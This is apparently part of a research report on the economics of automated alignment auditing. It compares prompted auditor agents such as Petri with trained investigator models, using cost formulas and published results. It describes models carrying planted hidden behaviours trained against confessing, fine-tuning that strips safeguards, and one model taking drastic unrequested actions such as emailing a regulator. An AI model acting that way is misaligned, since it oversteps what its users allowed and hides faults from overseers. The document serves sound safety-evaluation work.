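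A team can rarely choose the target's price, because the target is the model it wants to learn about. If a team used Haiku to audit Fable 5.2, it would pay Haiku's prices for the auditor's turns and Fable's prices for the target's answers, about $1.20 in total.

Petri can run each scenario several times to check whether a result holds up. These repetitions are called epochs, and the cost rises in proportion to their number. Five epochs with Sonnet would cost about $685. Meridian Labs suggests starting with a limit of five audits, which would cost about $4.

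### Measured audits

Few published sources report the cost of a prompted audit. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes closest. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 the customer's training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate the danger from 0 to 10.

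The agent had tools for reading the data and questioning both models. An average audit took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 that OpenAI charged for the average fine-tuning job in the study.

The formula gives a similar answer. Under the same assumptions as before, the auditor reads 420,000 tokens over 24 turns. At Sonnet 4's list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it would cost $1.44 without caching and $0.41 with it. The measured cost of a dollar falls between the two. This is only a loose check, because the agents in this study asked single questions instead of holding conversations. They also gave the final score themselves, so the measured cost doesn't include a separate judge.

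A dollar also bought a fairly weak audit. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of audits of harmless models, this version caught 20.3% of the harmful ones. With every tool available, the auditor caught 56.2%, but Egler and colleagues report only that such audits take longer and cost more. One of those extra tools runs a set of 330 harmful prompts against a model, with a judge to read every answer. A single turn can therefore set off hundreds of calls, and counting turns stops being a good guide to the cost. (Another version ran ten audits and gave their reports to an eleventh agent, which would cost over $10.)

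Petri's own published figures are counts of transcripts. Anthropic's pilot in October 2025 ran 111 seeds with each of five auditors, producing 555 transcripts per target. Five judges then scored each transcript, for 2,775 scores per target. At the Sonnet and Opus prices used above, the conversations would cost about $300 per target and the judging about $720, or roughly $14,000 in total for all 14 targets.

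So in the pilot, judging would have cost more than twice as much as the audits. Some repetition is worth paying for, because judges are inconsistent. When Anthropic had the same judge score a transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A second score costs 26 cents, compared with 81 cents for a new audit.

*Petri 2.0* used more seeds but fewer models. Two auditors ran 181 seeds each, which made 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores. At the same prices, this would cost about $480 per target, less than half as much as the pilot.

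SimpleAudit, a smaller tool, may be cheaper to run. Petri uses about 1.7 times as many tokens per run, according to SimpleAudit's own paper, *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*.

### Failed audits

Some audits produce nothing useful but still cost money. Petri's judge scores the quality of the audit as well as the target's behaviour. The quality measures include whether the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises dropping or repeating audits that do badly on these measures.

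Audits can fail often with a poorly suited auditor. In Anthropic's pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts, though one bad call doesn't always ruin an audit. If a tenth of audits fail, each valid one costs 90 cents instead of 81, which is a small increase. Unnoticed failures do more damage, because a target can look safe when the auditor never properly tested it.

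### Preparation

A prompted auditor also has fixed costs. Anthropic repeatedly refined its auditor's instructions and spent several hours comparing the auditor's simulated users with real ones. Building a similar auditor from scratch would probably take at least a month of an engineer's time, which costs $16,000 at the $100 an hour assumed for trained investigators.

Most users don't pay that, because Petri is free and includes the instructions, the tools and the built-in seeds. A team that wants only the default tests therefore has almost no fixed cost.

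A team with its own questions has to write its own seeds. *Petri 2.0* reports that most of this work goes into listing possible behaviours and scenarios. Anthropic's researchers then draft rough seeds, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise the seeds where the auditor misbehaved. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to check whether a seed can elicit misbehaviour at all.

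Writing a new seed probably takes at least the 15 minutes that Anthropic needed to recreate an existing evaluation. If each took 15 minutes to an hour, the 70 seeds that *Petri 2.0* added would cost $1,750 to $7,000 in staff time, or $25 to $100 each. Running a seed would cost less than a dollar, so reusing seeds on many targets saves far more than shortening the audits.

Making the scenarios realistic takes separate preparation. For one later project, Anthropic filled a directory by hand with real system prompts, tools and codebases for the auditor to draw on. That work can also be reused for other targets.

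### Reading the transcripts

Every run also has a labor cost, because people still have to read some of the results. A 30,000-token transcript is about 22,500 words, which takes an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. At $100 an hour, reading one transcript in full costs $150, more than the whole default run with Sonnet.

Nobody reads every transcript. Anthropic found that highlighting the judge's citations in the transcript made reading much faster. If highlighting cut the time to five minutes per transcript, reading the worst 17 of 170 would take almost an hour and a half and cost about $140, roughly as much as all the API calls in the run.

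## How many audits does it take for training to pay off?

Training an investigator pays off after about 470 findings, though fairly small changes to the assumptions can push that into the thousands or mean that training never pays off. The simplest calculation uses the same prices but counts audits instead, and puts the break-even point at about 2,500. That figure is misleading because it treats one prompt from a trained investigator as equal to a whole conversation by a prompted agent.

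### Cost per use

Suppose training costs $F$ once, each use of the trained investigator then costs $c_t$, and each audit by a prompted agent costs $c_p$. After $N$ uses, a team has spent $F + c_t N$ with the investigator or $c_p N$ with the agent. The two are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{F}{c_p - c_t}$$

The examples below start from these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
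| $F$ | $2,364 | One training run: 288 GPU-hours at $3 an hour, plus $1,500 of API calls |
| $c_t$ | $0.05 | One prompt, the target's answer and the judge's score |
| $c_p$ | $1 | One complete multi-turn audit |

The training figures are based on Transluce's published costs but assume a slightly higher GPU rental price. They seem typical for a model of this size. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a paper unrelated to auditing, also reports about 288 GPU-hours per run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The figure of one dollar per audit comes from Egler and colleagues' measurements and may be a little high. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about 60 cents per multi-turn audit with Claude Opus 4.7, though those audits looked for faults in test questions, not in models.

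With these values, $N^*$ is $2,364 / 0.95$, or about 2,500 uses. Adding $5,000 for 50 hours of an engineer's time raises it to about 7,750. If the team is building its first investigator and the whole project costs $25,000, $N^*$ is about 26,300 uses.

The price of the investigator's prompts hardly matters here. If they were free, break-even would fall only from 2,488 uses to 2,364.

### Cost per finding

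One use of a prompted agent can involve up to 30 turns of conversation, while one use of a trained investigator like Li and colleagues' involves a single prompt. The two are unlikely to find equally much per use, so it is more useful to compare their cost per valid, distinct finding.

If a share $y$ of uses produces a finding, a team needs $1/y$ uses on average to get one, and the finding costs $c/y$. Break-even, now counted in findings, comes at

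$$N^*_f = \frac{F}{\dfrac{c_p}{y_p} - \dfrac{c_t}{y_t}}$$

We assume that 10% of prompted audits produce a finding, and we guess that 1% of the investigator's prompts do. The 10% is close to a result in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, where 13% of a prompted agent's attempts uncovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

A finding then costs $10 with the prompted agent and $5 with the trained investigator, plus $2,364 upfront for training. Since the investigator saves $5 per finding, training pays off after about 473 findings ($2,364 / $5). By that point, each approach has cost about $4,730. The prompted agent has carried out 4,730 audits, and the investigator has written 47,300 prompts.

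If the investigator's yield is 0.5% instead of 1%, its findings also cost $10 each. It has no saving to set against the training bill, and training never pays. In general, the investigator has to satisfy

$$\frac{y_t}{y_p} > \frac{c_t}{c_p}$$

One of its prompts costs a twentieth as much as a prompted audit, so it must succeed more than a twentieth as often.

A team that needs fewer than 236 findings would not save money by training an investigator, even if the investigator's prompts, the target's answers and the judging were all free. A prompted agent could produce 236 findings for the price of the training run alone.

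### What counts towards the yield

The number of harmful models a team catches depends on how common they are among the models it audits, as well as on the auditor. Eight of the 13 fine-tuned models that Egler and colleagues audited were harmful. If only one in 100 were harmful, 1,000 of their audits at $1 each, with the same 20.3% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would catch about two harmful models, at a cost of about $490 each. The audits would also raise about ten false alarms, so someone would have to check 12 flagged models to find the two harmful ones.

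Rarity alone doesn't favour either approach, however. If both yields fell to a tenth of their assumed values, a finding would cost $100 with prompting and $50 with the investigator. Training would break even after 47 findings instead of 473, but this would take the same number of audits and prompts.

Repetition is a bigger problem for trained investigators. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make targets withdraw correct answers. It succeeded in 51.6% of tests against Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, but every message accused the target of mixing things up and told it to acknowledge the mistake. A team with a strict definition of "distinct" would count all of these successes as a single finding rather than a 51.6% yield.

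Some repetition is unavoidable even for a varied auditor. Suppose a target has 500 discoverable faults and each valid success is equally likely to reveal any of them. After $n$ successes, the expected number of distinct faults is

$$500\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{n}\right]$$

For 473 successes, this gives only 306 distinct findings, though each approach still costs $4,730 at break-even.

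That calculation assumes that both auditors can find all 500. If the trained investigator uses only a few tricks and can find only 100, training cannot pay off at the assumed prices, because the prompted agent could find 100 for not much more than $1,000. Huang and colleagues got more variety by training separate investigators, each on a single test case. The investigators settled on different patterns, though some patterns rarely worked on other cases. This approach also requires paying for several training runs.

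### The target and the judge

However cheap the auditor is, the team still has to pay for the target and the judge. The next table divides the cost of one finding among the three roles. It assumes that the $1 cost of a prompted audit is made up of 40 cents for the auditor, 30 cents for the target and 30 cents for the judge. The 5-cent cost of an investigator's prompt is made up of 0.1 cents for the investigator, 1 cent for the target and 3.9 cents for the judge.

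| Cost of one finding | Prompted agent (10 audits) | Trained investigator (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| Target | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Judge | $3.00 | $3.90 |
| Total | $10.00 | $5.00 |

The investigator cuts the auditor's part of the cost by more than 97%, but the total falls by only half. Making the investigator cheaper would save at most another 10 cents per finding. A cheaper judge would save much more. If judging cost 1 cent per prompt, a finding would cost $2.10 and training would break even after about 300 findings.

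The judge can also account for most of the cost of training. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, estimates that one run with a 4-billion-parameter model cost roughly $700, of which $576 went to the judge.

For ordinary chat, the trained investigator saves more per finding when the target is more expensive, because it needs fewer of the target's answers. It needs 100 per finding, while a prompted agent needs 300 (10 audits of 30 turns). If each answer costs 10 cents instead of 1 cent, a finding costs $37 with the prompted agent and $14 with the investigator, so the investigator saves $23 instead of $5. Training also becomes more expensive, because it uses the target's answers too. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect for the data used to train a small helper model, where the API bill was $260 and leaving out the most expensive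 target model cut it to about $150. With Transluce's figures of $5,000 to $10,000 in API calls for a flagship target, training breaks even after 255 to 472 findings, no later than before.

The result is very different when the target is an agent that has to complete a whole task before anyone can see whether it misbehaves. The investigator then needs 100 completed tasks per finding, while the prompted agent needs 10. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI models as drug researchers, shows what such tasks can cost. One attempt cost $0.26 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $4.14 with Claude Opus 5. Putting those prices into the table gives:

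| Target's cost per attempt | Finding by prompted agent | Finding by trained investigator | Yield the investigator would need to match the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $9.60 | $30.00 | 3.1% |
| $4.14 | $48.40 | $418.00 | 8.6% |

In both rows, training never recovers its cost unless the investigator's yield is well above 1%. As the target accounts for more of the cost of each attempt, a cheaper auditor saves proportionally less, so the yield the investigator needs approaches the prompted agent's 10%.

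In this example, the investigator loses its advantage once running the target costs more than 3.3 cents per attempt. That limit is low, since even the cheapest model in *DrugTargetWorld* cost about 5 cents per attempt. The researchers ran that model themselves and based the figure on an assumed GPU rental price.

*AgentPrivArena* (2026) gives a rough check on how much a free auditor could save. It uses one model to audit how another handles private information during a task. The auditor accounts for only 23–24% of the tokens, but it writes most of the output, which usually costs about five times as much as input. At that ratio, the auditor would account for about half of the total cost, so a free one that worked equally well would save about half.

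Small targets that a team can run cheaply are the opposite case. *Phantom Gains* (2026) spent $1,465 on 1.8 million answers and some training, or less than a tenth of a cent per answer. If the target's answers cost a tenth of a cent each and training needs no API calls, $F$ is only $864. Each finding then costs $7.30 with the prompted auditor and $4.10 with the trained one, so training breaks even at 270 findings.

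### Paying for training again

The calculation so far assumes that the team trains its investigator once and uses it indefinitely. If the team has to retrain for every new target, it incurs $F$ each time. To recover that cost, the investigator must produce 473 findings between retrainings, which a prompted agent would need 4,730 audits to match.

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the auditor in those 60-cent audits in May 2026, and by early October Anthropic had released Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5. A team following only this line of models would therefore have had a new target at least every ten or eleven weeks. For retraining for each new target to pay off, the team would need to do the equivalent of about 470 prompted audits a week.

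Most known audit programmes are smaller. Petri's default run is about 170 audits, and *Petri 2.0* ran 362 for each target. A team that repeated the default run weekly for ten weeks would run 1,700 audits and get 170 findings, if all the findings were distinct. This would cost $1,700 with the prompted agent and about $3,200 with a newly trained investigator.

Large developers can exceed these volumes. When Anthropic examined OpenAI's models in 2025, its prompted agent produced thousands of simulated interactions. Five thousand would just justify one retraining, saving $136. At that rate, recovering $5,000 of initial engineering would take 37 targets, or two if each target produced twice as many findings.

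Retraining may cost less than the first run, though. Li and colleagues reused the model from their first training stage when they moved from harmful sentences to misconceptions. A team adding a behaviour for the same target could skip that stage in the same way.

Training an investigator to target a single behaviour can cost even less. Huang and colleagues trained on 73 test cases, with 32 samples of each and three passes through the data, which comes to about 7,000 queries for a single-turn investigator. At 5 cents per query and an assumed $150 of GPU time, such a run would cost $500 and pay for itself after 100 findings. But an investigator that settles on one pattern is unlikely to produce 100 distinct findings about one behaviour.

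The alternative is to train investigators on general conversations and use them for many behaviours. Huang and colleagues did this with 140,000 conversations per target, or 7,000 for each of 20 behaviours, which is the same number as training separately for each behaviour. The shared investigators succeeded less often than the separately trained ones, but Huang and colleagues suggest that sharing could become more efficient with more than 100 behaviours.

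Prompted auditors also need updates, but usually only to their instructions. Anthropic took "only a few days" to design, refine and generate four evaluations with Bloom and run them on 16 models. Three days of one person's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,400, about as much as one training run. Spread over the 64 combinations of model and behaviour, that is less than $40 each, before the cost of the audits. Training a separate investigator for each of the 16 models would cost about $38,000.

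### What carries over to new targets and behaviours

Whether a team needs to retrain for a new target depends on how much the investigator's yield drops on that target. In the main example, the yield can fall by up to half, from 1% to 0.5%, before the investigator loses its cost advantage. At 0.5%, each finding costs $10, which is no cheaper than using the prompted agent.

The loss outside a family of models is probably even larger than Li and colleagues' success rates suggest. Those rates, 98% against a larger Llama model and 28% against GPT-4o, count a request as successful if any of 25 prompts works, which hides much of the difference. If every prompt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, a set of 25 would succeed with probability

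$$1 - (1 - p)^{25}$$

A success rate of 98% then implies that about 14% of individual prompts work, and a rate of 28% implies about 1.3%, an elevenfold drop. The real drop could be quite different because some requests are harder than others, but a drop close to elevenfold would end the investigator's cost advantage.

Even the 28% success rate depended on the training data. When Li and colleagues used machine-written conversations instead of real ones, the rate fell to at most 8% against GPT-4o and from 26% to zero against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both targets are now old, and no one seems to have published a test of how well an investigator trained on one frontier model works on its successor.

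Huang and colleagues tested whether investigators trained against one of three models (Mistral, Llama and Qwen) also worked on the others. The goal was again to make the target withdraw a correct answer. The investigator trained against Llama transferred best, using a blunt, general message that told the target it was wrong and should admit its mistake. The one trained against Mistral transferred worst, though it had the highest success rate on its own target (58%, against 46% for the Llama investigator). It stated a wrong answer in the same format as the right one, which worked on Mistral. With only three investigators this could be chance, but a team that wants an investigator to last might do better to train it against a target that is hard to fool.

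Transfer across behaviours looks more promising. Huang and colleagues found that training on one of their 73 test cases gave an average success rate of about 30% across all of them, though the result depended heavily on which case they chose. Burzyński and colleagues trained their investigator on eight behaviours at once, and it had substantial success on 39 others it had never seen. So training probably pays off most for a developer that tests many behaviours in models from its own family.

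For $100, a team can check whether an old investigator still works by sending 2,000 of its prompts to the new target. About 20 findings would suggest it has kept its 1% yield. Ten or fewer would suggest the team should retrain it or use a prompted agent.

### Findings from the training run

The auditor also searches for problems during training, and some of the training transcripts contain findings that the team can keep. The calculation so far leaves out the value of these findings.

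If sorting through the transcripts produces 100 valid, distinct findings, those findings would have cost $1,000 by prompting. The part of $F$ still to recover falls from $2,364 to $1,364, which another 273 findings from audits will cover. If the transcripts produce 236 such findings, the team recovers roughly all of $F$ before the investigator's first audit. Nvidia's training run produced 181,100 answers, so it would reach 236 findings if only 0.13% of those answers contained a new one.

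Training transcripts need sorting because they include many near-copies and some prompts that scored well only because the judge made a mistake. The team should therefore score them again with a different judge, which would cost $390 for 10,000 transcripts at 3.9 cents each.

A finding can also be a general description instead of a single transcript. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes preliminary work at Transluce that makes controlled changes to the prompt features its investigators have learned to use. Once a team knows which features matter, it can test them on later models without retraining the investigator.

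If the aim is only to collect findings like these, though, there are alternatives to training. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of finding categories of ordinary questions that make a model behave badly. One used reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes categories. The other repeatedly prompted a strong model to describe what the most successful questions so far had in common. Both beat random sampling, but the prompted search tended to need fewer queries to reach good results, especially when the budget was small.

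One category was questions in Chinese asking for a numbered list of future technological developments, which tended to produce predictions that AI would rule humanity. A team can use a description like that to generate new questions for every later model. Both methods relied on other trained models to write the questions and score the answers, so the comparison isn't purely between training and prompting, and those models are also a fixed cost.

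### How sensitive is the answer?

The yields matter more than the training bill. Doubling $F$ doubles the break-even volume, but doubling the prompted agent's yield means that training never pays. The table starts from the main example and shows the effect of changing one part of it at a time. (Running the target locally changes both the training bill and the cost of a finding.)

| Change to the main example | Fixed cost | Finding by prompted agent | Finding by trained investigator | Break-even, in findings |
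|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,364 | $10.00 | $5.00 | 473 |
| $5,000 of engineering time | $7,364 | $10.00 | $5.00 | 1,473 |
| Full cost of a first investigator | $25,000 | $10.00 | $5.00 | 5,000 |
| Separate training for each of four targets | $9,456 | $10.00 | $5.00 | 1,891 in total |
| 100 findings kept from training | $1,364 | $10.00 | $5.00 | 273 more |
| Prompted audit costs 81 cents | $2,364 | $8.10 | $5.00 | 763 |
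| Prompted audit costs 60 cents | $2,364 | $6.00 | $5.00 | 2,364 |
| Prompted agent's yield is 5% | $2,364 | $20.00 | $5.00 | 158 |
| Prompted agent's yield is 20% | $2,364 | $5.00 | $5.00 | Never |
| Investigator's yield is 2% | $2,364 | $10.00 | $2.50 | 315 |
| Investigator's yield is 0.5% | $2,364 | $10.00 | $10.00 | Never |
| Judging costs 1 cent per investigator prompt | $2,364 | $10.00 | $2.10 | 299 |
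| Team runs a small target itself | $864 | $7.30 | $4.10 | 270 |
| Target is an agent costing 26 cents per attempt | $2,364 | $9.60 | $30.00 | Never |

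## Does a stronger auditor find more for the money?

A stronger auditor sometimes finds more for the money. In the published experiments, better tools and better search have raised success more reliably than a bigger auditor has, and spending more has sometimes made audits worse. No known study compares a trained investigator with a prompted agent at equal cost on the same targets. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change only one thing about a prompted agent.

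### Running the audit again

The simplest way to strengthen an auditor is to run it more times. One of the agents Anthropic built in 2025 had to uncover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It could chat with the model, search the model's training data and use tools that read the model's internal activity. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

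Suppose every run has an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, and the pooling agent always recognises the right answer. Then $n$ runs succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.87^{n}$$

which reaches 43% at four runs. So the improvement cost at least about four times as much as a single run, and probably more, since pooling is unlikely to work perfectly. A single agent needs 7.7 runs per win on average. Pooling four runs at a time needs 9.5, and if it took ten runs to reach 42%, each win would cost 24.

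Pooling therefore doesn't make wins any cheaper, but it does produce a usable answer. A team that runs eight separate agents gets eight reports, of which perhaps one is right, and has to work out which. That may also be the hard part, because ten independent runs would win 75% of the time if the team could always recognise the right answer.

Both success rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game. Another agent from the same project held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review many suspicious transcripts.

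### Better tools for the same model

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested what different tools add to a fixed auditor. Its 56 target models each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair then received stronger training against confessing than the other.

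The auditor was always Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model prompted to investigate. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

Three of the tools get the target to write something other than an ordinary reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and with prefilling, it continues an answer that the auditor has started. Each tool came in a plain version, which Haiku had to operate itself, and an automated version, in which a helper model wrote many prompts, ran the target on all of them and gave Haiku the results.

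| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Runs per success | Break-even price of a run (ordinary chat = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% | 1.7 | 1.63 |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% | 1.9 | 1.50 |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| Plain versions of the same tools | 34.5–35.0% | 2.9 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% | 3.2 | 0.87 |
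| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% | 4.5 | 0.63 |

Automated text completion is worth buying if a run with it costs less than 1.63 times as much as a run without it. The plain version added nothing, largely because Haiku never called it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. So most of the automated version's gain came from queries that Haiku wouldn't have made by itself.

The case for a higher success rate is stronger once staff time enters the bill. If checking a guess takes five minutes at $100 an hour, ten guesses cost $83 to check. Each success would then take $235 of checking with ordinary chat and $144 with automated text completion. (The true figures should be lower, since repeated runs will produce many of the same guesses.)

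Extra spending can make an auditor's results worse, as it did with Petri's transcripts. The researchers ran Petri with 106 seeds on each target and gave Haiku the 50 most suspicious transcripts. At 81 cents an audit, the Petri runs would add about $86 per target, and Haiku did worse with the transcripts than without them. Most of the default seeds set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which have little to do with the planted behaviours. When Haiku read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue Petri's hypotheses.

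The transcripts helped where they were relevant. Haiku went from 17 to 41 successes in 64 runs at identifying models that defer to mistaken users, but its score fell from 60 to 37 for models that withhold information to protect animals.

*Petri*'s own auditor showed no convincing benefit from transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour either, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). Giving it a codebase sometimes made it elicit less misbehaviour. Both additions also raise the cost by lengthening the auditor's input.

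### Harder targets

The gains in AuditBench depend heavily on how the target learned its behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents and then weakly trained against confessing, and 82.6% of the time on those strongly trained against it. Since the four groups of models are equal in size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations.

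Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which consisted of models trained on conversations and strongly trained against confessing. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a team auditing such a model would have spent extra money on tools for little or no benefit.

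Nobody knows which group most resembles a real model with a hidden problem. Text completion may work so well on document-trained models partly because it has them produce text like their training data.

Expensive access to the target's internals didn't reliably beat clever prompting. On the easiest version of one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features raised this to eight, and activation oracles, models that describe another model's internal activity in words, raised it to 14. Automated prefilling and automated text completion, which don't require access to the internals, each reached 15.

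### Paying for a stronger model

AuditBench used Haiku throughout, so it can't show what a larger auditor would add. Anthropic's Petri pilot compared five auditors on the same seeds, and none was clearly best. GPT-5 seemed better than the others at auditing Claude Sonnet models. But o4-mini's earlier lead disappeared when the instructions changed, so their wording apparently mattered about as much as the choice of model.

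The pilot's measure was also a poor guide to value for money. It averaged the judges' scores for misaligned behaviour across all the transcripts, so an auditor that elicited the same fault a hundred times could outscore one that found ten different faults. The judges also disagreed. GPT-5 rated several OpenAI targets as less misaligned than the other judges did, and o4-mini gave almost every target low scores.

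*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences. It had four auditor models use the same scenarios in conversations with three targets that had planted quirks. Claude Opus 4.1 produced the largest gap in scores between the quirky targets and ordinary versions of the same models. For one quirk, growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the gap was about one point out of ten with GPT-5 as auditor and about six with the other auditors.

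Gupta and colleagues thought GPT-5 was better than Opus at simulating technical environments such as coding tasks, while Opus was better at conversation, so GPT-5 isn't necessarily a weak auditor in general. Opus also had some advantage in this comparison because it wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts.

Both comparisons use models that are now more than a year old, so neither shows how much today's strongest model adds. At the token counts and prices used for the Petri estimates, replacing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor, with the same target and judge, would raise the cost of an audit only from 81 cents to about $1.10. Opus would have to find about 36% more to justify the extra cost. It could easily do that in a difficult software simulation, because Anthropic says that complex technical environments may exceed an auditor's ability to imitate them, but it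 might not in a chat about self-harm.

Money can be better spent on a stronger judge than on a stronger auditor. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of different sizes with GPT-5. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave mild or passing grades to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as serious failures. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 contradicted its own earlier ratings 4% of the time.

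In the break-even example, a prompted audit costs $1, of which 30 cents goes to the judge, and 10% of audits produce a finding. If a free judge missed 44% of the findings, the price of one would go up:

$$\frac{\$0.70}{0.10 \times 0.56} = \$12.50$$

instead of $10. A free judge that missed only 10% would bring it down to $7.78. For the trained investigator, the sums come out differently because judging makes up most of its bill. Even with the free judge that misses 44%, a finding would cost about $2 instead of $5. But these sums ignore false alarms, and a weak judge may raise plenty of them.

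### Finding faults and comparing models

Meridian Labs blames most disappointing Petri audits on weak auditors, but Gautam and colleagues warn that an auditor can be too strong. They tested SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations choosing between models, such as a Norwegian public agency looking for a chatbot. The two pieces of advice are compatible because finding faults and comparing models are different tasks.

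A rough calculation shows why. Suppose one target misbehaves in 5% of attempts and another in 20%. A more persistent auditor makes more attempts in each conversation, and the conversation fails if any attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the failure rates are:

| Attempts per conversation | Safer target fails | Less safe target fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
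| 10 | 40% | 89% | 49 points |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 8 points |

An auditor looking for examples of misbehaviour should keep trying, since each extra attempt makes finding one more likely. For comparing targets, ten attempts are much better than one, but fifty are worse than one or ten.

Gautam and colleagues found a result similar to the one in the last row. They audited models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on eight Norwegian scenarios, running each combination of target, auditor and judge ten times. They tested each target in its ordinary version and in a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, moving from a 35-billion to a 122-billion-parameter auditor made the two versions harder to tell apart at every target size. For the 4-billion-parameter target, the chance that an ordinary run scored as safer than an altered run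 fell from 97% to 89%. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the ordinary models' scores clustered near the bottom of the scale, and the differences between them largely disappeared.

So whether an auditor is too strong depends on its targets. GPT-5 can push a 4-billion-parameter model's scores to the bottom of the scale, but that is little evidence about whether a frontier auditor is too strong for a frontier target. Gautam and colleagues recommend matching the auditor to the range of models being compared, and using the same model as auditor and judge.

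They then ran the same tests on Petri, checking whether its scores separate ordinary models from altered ones, depend mainly on the target, and stabilise over repeated runs. Petri's general measure of concerning behaviour passed, separating the two kinds of model more than 99% of the time with suitable judges and auditors. Only about a third of Petri's 38 default dimensions accounted for much of the difference, though, so a team comparing models with Petri should choose its dimensions before looking at the results.

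Comparison also needs more repetition than discovery does. A single SimpleAudit score for an ordinary target differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points out of 100, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. The second figure understates the error because the nine runs were part of the ten-run average. If runs vary independently, an error of 8.3 points for a single run implies that a ten-run average is still typically off by nearly 3 points. Ten runs per model are therefore enough to detect a 20-point difference between two models but not a 3-point one.

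Petri used an average of 717,000 tokens per run and SimpleAudit 422,000, but that ratio of 1.7 doesn't translate directly into money. Petri's auditor used 3.2 times as many tokens as SimpleAudit's, but 306,000 of its 467,000 tokens were cached text, which is very cheap to reread. At Sonnet 5.5's basic prices, Petri's auditor would cost about 44 cents per run and SimpleAudit's about 35 cents without caching. SimpleAudit's targets also wrote more, and output costs more than input, so either tool could be cheaper on a commercial service.

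### Longer or more careful conversations

A team can also spend more on each conversation. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this at similar cost. Both started from ordinary 30-turn Petri audits. One gave the auditor 235 turns, spread over several branches of the conversation. The other kept 30 turns but made the auditor draft four versions of every action. A copy of the target criticised each draft twice for realism, and the most realistic version went into the conversation.

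On all three targets in this comparison, the worst branch of the longer audits scored higher for concerning behaviour than either an ordinary audit or a carefully drafted one. Some of that difference comes from picking the highest of several scores, which selects for luck and judging errors as well as real faults.

The carefully drafted audits were more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed a copy of the target one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more real. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the copy chose the carefully drafted audit in 28% of comparisons, but chose even the most realistic branches of the long audits in only 18%. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the most realistic branches were about as unconvincing as ordinary audits.

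Realism also changed which faults appeared. Realistic, carefully drafted audits elicited more concerning behaviour than ordinary ones from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less from GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after the auditor presented it with documented wrongdoing and a blunt order to ignore it. The realistic audits didn't set up such stark situations, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. If real users also rarely create those situations, some of the findings missing from the realistic audits matter little.

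Under the assumptions in the Petri cost estimate, the auditor's part of a 235-turn audit costs about $4.64 with caching, while eight separate 30-turn audits provide 240 turns for about $2.36. The long audit costs more because the auditor keeps rereading a conversation that gets longer. But the auditor can't use what it learns in one short audit in the others, so the long audit is worth the extra money only if the auditor makes good use of what it has already tried.

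### Searching without training

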